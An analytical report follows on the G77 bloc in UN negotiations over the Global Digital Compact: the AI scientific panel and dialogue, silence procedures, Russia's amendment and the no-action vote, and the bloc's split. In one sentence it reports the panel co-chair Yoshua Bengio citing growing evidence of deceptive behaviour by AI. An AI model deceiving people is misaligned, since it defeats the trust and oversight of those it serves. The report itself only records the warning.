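The Compact left the details of the AI panel and dialogue to later talks, which began in January 2025 under the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. Iraq now chaired the Group, and Kenya negotiated on its behalf. The Group had become far more ambitious. In its statement of 19 February 2025, it asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments elect the scientists who lead the work. Government representatives would sit in the AI panel's plenary, member states would elect its bureau with equitable geographical representation, and independent experts would staff the working groups.

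The co-facilitators instead suggested a selection committee. In its statement of 14 March, the G77 said that it "strongly rejects" this idea and called for a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Governments that have elected a panel's leaders may find it harder to dismiss its findings. A committee of experts might also favour candidates from the well-known universities and companies of rich countries. But governments with a say over the leadership might protect their own interests, and a body with several layers could struggle to keep up with AI. The European Union gave priority to the panel's scientific independence.

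In 2024 the Group had warned about the cost of new bodies, but its plan now included a plenary, a bureau, a steering committee, working groups and a fellowship programme. The Group also rejected building the dialogue out of existing forums, although the Compact places it "in the margins" of existing UN meetings. It wanted separate tracks for governments and for everyone else, with policy recommendations at the end. It opposed moving the dialogue to a different place each year because this would make it harder for developing countries to take part.

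On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the AI panel and the AI dialogue without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel has 40 experts and no plenary of governments. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, so states decide the final list but do not elect the leadership. In July, negotiators had added wording that encouraged broad representation of countries at different levels of technological development, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

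In its statement at the Compact's adoption, the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, above all capacity-building. This is fair only if the IPCC model was not one of those priorities.

### The panel's members and first report

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed Guterres's nominees for three years, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States had requested the vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to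 "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can only publish assessments, so the objection to regulation does not fit it well.

Other Western governments supported the appointments. The European Union and Britain stressed the panel's independence, and Britain asked the members to publish their rules on handling evidence and disagreement. Ukraine abstained because the panel had a Russian member who, it said, helped manage a state-owned bank. Uruguay, which now spoke for the Group, regretted that there had been a vote. Among the Group's members, Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia abstained.

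The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with the full report due in 2027. The panel's two co-chairs put the risks first in the press release (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, which is a member of the Group, warned that the forces driving AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits.

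### The first dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, far more than at any AI Safety Summit. In its statement of 8 April, the G77 had asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend.

The Group drew a different lesson from the panel's report than the co-chairs had. Speaking for the Group in Geneva, Uruguay said the report confirmed what developing countries had long argued, that computing power, data, models and expertise are concentrated in a few places and that AI could deepen existing inequalities. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and did not mention the warning about catastrophic harm. It supported human oversight and safe, trustworthy AI, but said countries would need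 practical help to apply these principles.

Uruguay proposed four priorities: permanent capacity-building, working arrangements for voluntary finance, a dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. It was cautious on data. It saw merit in "further exploring" the idea of "Data for Development" and asked for help with national data governance, but did not repeat the Group's February 2024 call for international rules.

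The dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, rather than the policy recommendations the Group had wanted in 2025. The summary does include one of the Group's main points, that developing countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. The next dialogue will move to New York in May 2027.

Agreement on the two bodies has become harder since then. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft includes support for the panel and dialogue. The European Union objected that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed the substance, and Britain said the draft lacked consensus. Since only 79 states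 voted in favour, at least 55 of the bloc's 134 members did not support it. One of them, Zambia, whose ambassador had helped draft the Compact, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

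## The objections of July 2024 and the Russian amendment of 22 September

The co-facilitators hoped to end the negotiations with Rev. 3, the July draft in which they had dropped the AI fund and the talks on common data rules. They circulated it to member states on Friday, 12 July 2024, under a "silence procedure", in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects, or "breaks silence", before a deadline. The General Assembly first used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024).

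The procedure saves time and protects what states have already settled, because an objection reopens only the passages that the objector names (DNSRF, *Global Digital Compact revision 4*, 2024). It probably also discourages minor complaints, since a government that dislikes one sentence has to decide whether to hold up the text over it. The drawback is that states must decide quickly. They had until 3 p.m. New York time on Tuesday, 16 July, to object, according to ICANN (2024), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. With a weekend in between, the Group's 134 members had about two working days to read the draft and decide by consensus whether to reject it.

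They rejected it, and so did many others. Within an hour of the deadline, *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (Disspain, 2024), an email thread among internet specialists, listed the G77, India, Russia, the United States, Britain, "CANZ" (Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and "EC" among the objectors. India belongs to the G77, so its separate entry suggests it had objections of its own. One reader asked whether "EC" meant the European Commission or Ecuador. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) names the European Union and counts more than ten objecting states. DENIC gives the date as 17 July, but ICANN and several others give 16 July, which is almost certainly right.

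### The reopened paragraphs

The co-facilitators had published every earlier draft, but not this one. In the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, campaigners complained that they still had no official copy. The UN had posted a version on its website by 23 August, when the South Centre cited it. The objections stayed private. When a subscriber to the *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* thread wanted to check which Latin American countries had broken silence, another replied that this was "not public information".

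What outsiders know about the disputed passages comes mainly from two people. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, gives the broad ranges, which he learned indirectly. Veni Markovski of ICANN quotes some of the individual paragraphs:

- Paragraphs 26 to 28, on internet governance. Markovski names paragraph 27, on the role of the Internet Governance Forum, 28(b), on voluntary funding for the Forum, and 28(d), on internet shutdowns.
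- Paragraphs 49 to 56, on AI, which include the AI panel and the AI dialogue.
- Paragraphs 63 to 72, on follow-up. Markovski names paragraphs 67 and 70, which give the WSIS processes and the Forum a part in carrying out the Compact.

The list is probably incomplete. It omits data governance, although DENIC reports that Western governments also criticised that chapter, along with the plans for new institutions and the weak support for the Forum.

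The G77's letter of objection does not appear to be public, so its exact objections are unknown, but there are some clues in the next draft, Rev. 4. There the co-facilitators wrote that internet governance should follow the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". In the Tunis Agenda, this phrase refers to governments dealing with international internet policy on an equal footing. DNSRF describes it as a term that internet specialists distrust because governments could use it to justify new intergovernmental bodies. The co-facilitators also directed the voluntary funding for the Forum towards participation from developing countries. Both changes fit what the Group had been asking for since Kampala, but other objectors, including Russia, could have asked for the first.

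On shutdowns, Rev. 3 had required any restriction on internet access to respect "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". Rev. 4 replaced these tests with a weaker commitment that restrictions should follow national legislation and comply with international law. DNSRF calls this a major missed opportunity. No public source shows which governments wanted the change.

### August and September

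According to Markovski's update of 27 July (2024), the co-facilitators asked member states to return on 19 August to discuss the disputed passages. DENIC gives the date as 17 August, which was a Saturday. Surasky heard that the talks were slow and that positions clashed even within the G77. He names no countries and no source, but the claim is plausible because the Group's members could all dislike Rev. 3 without agreeing on what should replace it, and once the paragraphs were open, the Group needed common wording for each.

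On 22 August the UN's technology envoy held the first open consultation since May, where people outside government read two-minute statements. Rev. 4 became public unofficially on 28 August. The co-facilitators had again put the draft under a silence procedure, this time until 3 p.m. the next day, and DENIC reports that states again broke the silence. In a first reading included in Rahman's *GDC Rev 4 released* (2024), Fiona Alexander of American University noted that the draft kept the AI panel and the dialogue and was more cautious about digital public infrastructure.

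The co-facilitators then stopped negotiating. *Latest on GDC* (Alexander, 2024) reports that they passed a text dated 6 September to the President of the General Assembly and urged governments to accept it. The text made only two changes to Rev. 4, further weakening the language on shutdowns and replacing "abuse" with "exploitation". In the same thread, Justin Fair, a US State Department official, wrote that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were working on the Pact instead. Two weeks before the Summit, the Group therefore had little chance of recovering anything on technology or money in the Compact.

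The Compact still depended on the Pact, to which it was an annex. The Pact's co-facilitators issued its fourth revision on 13 September, and Surasky's *Pact for the Future Rev.4* (2024) finds the most rewording in the passages on international financial institutions and the environment. More objections followed. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) refers to "a series of broken silence procedures" before the Summit, without listing them. The Assembly's President, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, presented the final texts only on the eve of the meeting, according to *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024). Guterres prepared three speeches, for adoption, rejection or an unclear result, according to *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

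### The Russian amendment

According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Yang opened the meeting at 9.25 a.m. on 22 September and gave the floor to Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister.

Vershinin first objected to the procedure. In 2022 the Assembly had decided that states would agree the Pact "in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". He said several delegations had objected to the final text, so strictly speaking there was "nothing to adopt today". He accused the co-facilitators of including provisions "dictated to them mainly by Western countries" and of never holding a meeting for delegations to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph. He preferred to postpone adoption and keep negotiating.

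He had a point about the 2022 decision, since nobody could say that every state had agreed to the text in advance. But his account of the negotiations fits the Compact poorly. Delegations had gone through the draft section by section in the first reading, and the Group had then won several changes of wording.

If the Assembly insisted on going ahead, Vershinin continued, Russia wanted to amend the Pact. The proposal, document A/79/L.3, carries the same title as the Pact, UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Its six listed sponsors were Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. They wanted to insert one paragraph after paragraph 17 of the Pact, with three elements:

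- Governments would reaffirm that intergovernmental decisions drive the UN.
- They would reaffirm that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule in Article 2(7) of its Charter.
- They would ask the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its funds and programmes comply with this duty, and where they duplicate work, and to propose remedies within about a year.

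The first two elements mostly restate existing principles that many developing countries care about. The third would have had practical effects. A review of whether UN bodies interfere in domestic affairs could have been used against human rights work in particular, and Vershinin named the UN human rights office among the subjects that troubled Russia. In its summary, the United Nations (2024) also interpreted the amendment as downplaying the role of civil society and business. The amendment would not have changed any paragraph of the Compact itself.

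Vershinin presented all this as a defence of the global South against "further pressure from the collective West", which had not kept its earlier promises on development. The Group had often made a similar complaint, but the amendment offered the Group's members no money or technology.

### The no-action motion

The Republic of the Congo (Congo-Brazzaville, not the Democratic Republic of the Congo) replied on behalf of the African Group, which it chaired. Its delegate said that the negotiations had been difficult, that states now needed to show unity, and that the amendment would not help Africa achieve its "legitimate hopes and aspirations". He did not discuss the principle of non-interference. He proposed a no-action motion, which, if adopted, would prevent the Assembly from voting on the amendment.

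Yang treated this as a motion under rule 74 of the Assembly's procedure, which allows two speakers in favour and two against before an immediate vote. Mexico seconded the motion. Its delegate said that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations, so delegations had not been able to consider it properly. He added that Mexico would also have liked to propose amendments on its own priorities, but considered the draft the best result possible. This was a strong practical argument, because if one group of states could reopen the Pact at the last minute, others could do the same, and a compromise among 193 governments might not survive. Cameroon also supported the motion.

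Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, opposed the motion. Its delegate called it a "procedural manoeuvre" that reflected the arrogance of certain Western states, although an African country had proposed it. He said the substance of the amendment had come up in the negotiations and the drafters had ignored it. This does not quite contradict Mexico's statement, which was about the text. He also asked for legal advice on what "agreed in advance" meant. Belarus then asked the Assembly to consider the amendment on its merits.

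The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, the Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka and Thailand abstained. Uganda voted in favour.

The Assembly voted only on the motion, but some accounts confuse what the 143 votes were for. Mwangi and colleagues' *Highlights* describes them as votes against the amendment and counts Venezuela among the amendment's sponsors. TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection* lists the states that "voted against" directly under a headline about the Pact.

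Before the Assembly adopted the Pact, a Secretariat official told delegates that the cost of the AI panel and the dialogue was impossible to estimate until states had settled how the two would work. Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. Nobody requested a vote, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and both annexes, including the Compact. The opponents could have requested a vote, but they would almost certainly have lost, and a second count would have shown their isolation again.

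### How the bloc voted

Five of the seven opponents belong to the G77: North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria. Belarus and Russia do not. A comparison of the roll-call with the Group's membership list gives the full picture:

| Position on the motion | All UN members | Members of the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 143 | 89 |
| Against | 7 | 5 |
| Abstained | 15 | 14 |
| Did not vote | 28 | 25 |

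The bloc's column adds up to 133 because its remaining member, Palestine, is a UN observer without a vote. A bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024) lists the 28 states that did not vote and says they chose to be absent, but some may have had nobody in the room. Venezuela is among the 28, although it had just spoken against the motion.

The bloc therefore split, with two thirds of its voting members on one side and very few on the other. Its members cast most of the 143 votes, so the result is hard to describe as a Western victory over the South. But the abstainers included some of the bloc's most influential states. China and Cuba belong to the "like-minded" circle that Novoselova and Baumann describe, as does Egypt, which voted in favour. Uganda voted differently from both Cuba, which had chaired the Group in 2023, and Iraq, which would chair it in 2025.

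The African Group was less united than press reports suggested. The Associated Press wrote that Africa's 54 nations opposed Russia, but 42 of them voted for the motion, Sudan voted against it, Algeria abstained and ten did not vote. Those ten include Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and the Central African Republic, which the AP report gives as its four examples of Russian influence in Africa. The vote was still a setback for Russia, which claimed to be protecting the South, because an African country proposed the motion and 42 African countries backed it.

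These events are weak evidence about the bloc's unity on digital policy, because the motion concerned sovereignty and procedure, political questions on which the Group seldom coordinates. No one spoke for the G77 in the debate, and it could hardly have taken a position with members on both sides. As chair, Uganda had no common position to defend, and it voted with most of Africa.

China abstained, but its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records that at the follow-up debate on 7 October, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the Summit's results "hard won" and said that the UN should keep the leading role in AI governance, as the Group had also asked.

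### The dissociations

UN diplomats say a state dissociates itself when it lets a text pass without a vote but declares that it does not share the consensus. Vershinin had announced in advance that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, especially on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations in the UN's work, and the UN human rights office. After the vote Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, confirmed the decision on social media. He also compared the majority to a "herd" without the courage to stand up for its rights, according to The Irish Times' *Russia plays champion of the Global South in battling ‘collective West’*. That majority included many of the governments Russia had said it was protecting about an hour earlier.

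Argentina's dissociation mattered more for the G77 because Argentina is a member. It neither voted on the motion nor blocked the adoption. According to Argentina's Foreign Ministry, its minister, Diana Mondino, then told the Summit that many points in the Pact and its annexes were open to objection or "retrogressive" for the country's new agenda. She said that the negotiations were well advanced when her government took office, and that its proposals "were not always taken into account". Her objections had little in common with Russia's complaint that the text served the West. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024), an Argentine fact-check, confirmed with the UN that every member state, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact. The dissociation had no immediate legal effect because the Pact is not binding.

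Governments that joined the consensus also qualified their support for parts of it. On 7 October the United States said that the Pact and its annexes created no new obligations under international law, and that there was no internationally agreed estimate of the SDG funding gap. The European Union called a global AI fund "only one potential option" for financing.

### Nabbanja's speech for the bloc

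Robinah Nabbanja, Uganda's prime minister, spoke for the Group in the plenary after the adoption. Her speech, published by the G77, is mainly about development. She thanked the co-facilitators of all three texts and called the negotiations "long, complex but constructive", which was very different from Vershinin's account. She hoped the Pact would not become "another futile exercise".

She welcomed commitments on social protection, women's access to science and technology, private investment in innovation, countries with heavy debts, and new money for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. From the Compact she singled out an "Annual Global Dialogue" on AI governance and "an inclusive process towards international data governance arrangements". Both descriptions are closer to the June draft than to the weaker text the Assembly had just adopted. She did not mention the AI panel or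 the lost AI fund. These omissions may mean little, because Yang had warned speakers that he would cut off their microphones after five minutes.

Nabbanja expressed one regret, that the Pact "falls short" in recognising what is needed to close the gap between the support developing countries receive and what they need to deal with climate change and environmental damage. This includes developed countries meeting their obligations on capacity-building, technology transfer and "adequate, sufficient, predictable" finance. The money she asked for was to help developing countries carry out their national climate plans, adapt to a warmer climate and respond to losses and damage. The Associated Press instead reported her regret as being about the general gap between rich and poor countries.

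Quoting the passage as the Group's judgment of the Compact would therefore be wrong. The co-facilitators had cut the same three adjectives from the Compact in July, but Nabbanja did not complain about that. She described the Pact and its annexes as imperfect "opportunities to recommit" to the SDGs, and ended with a Swahili saying that nobody can know her pain without wearing her shoes.
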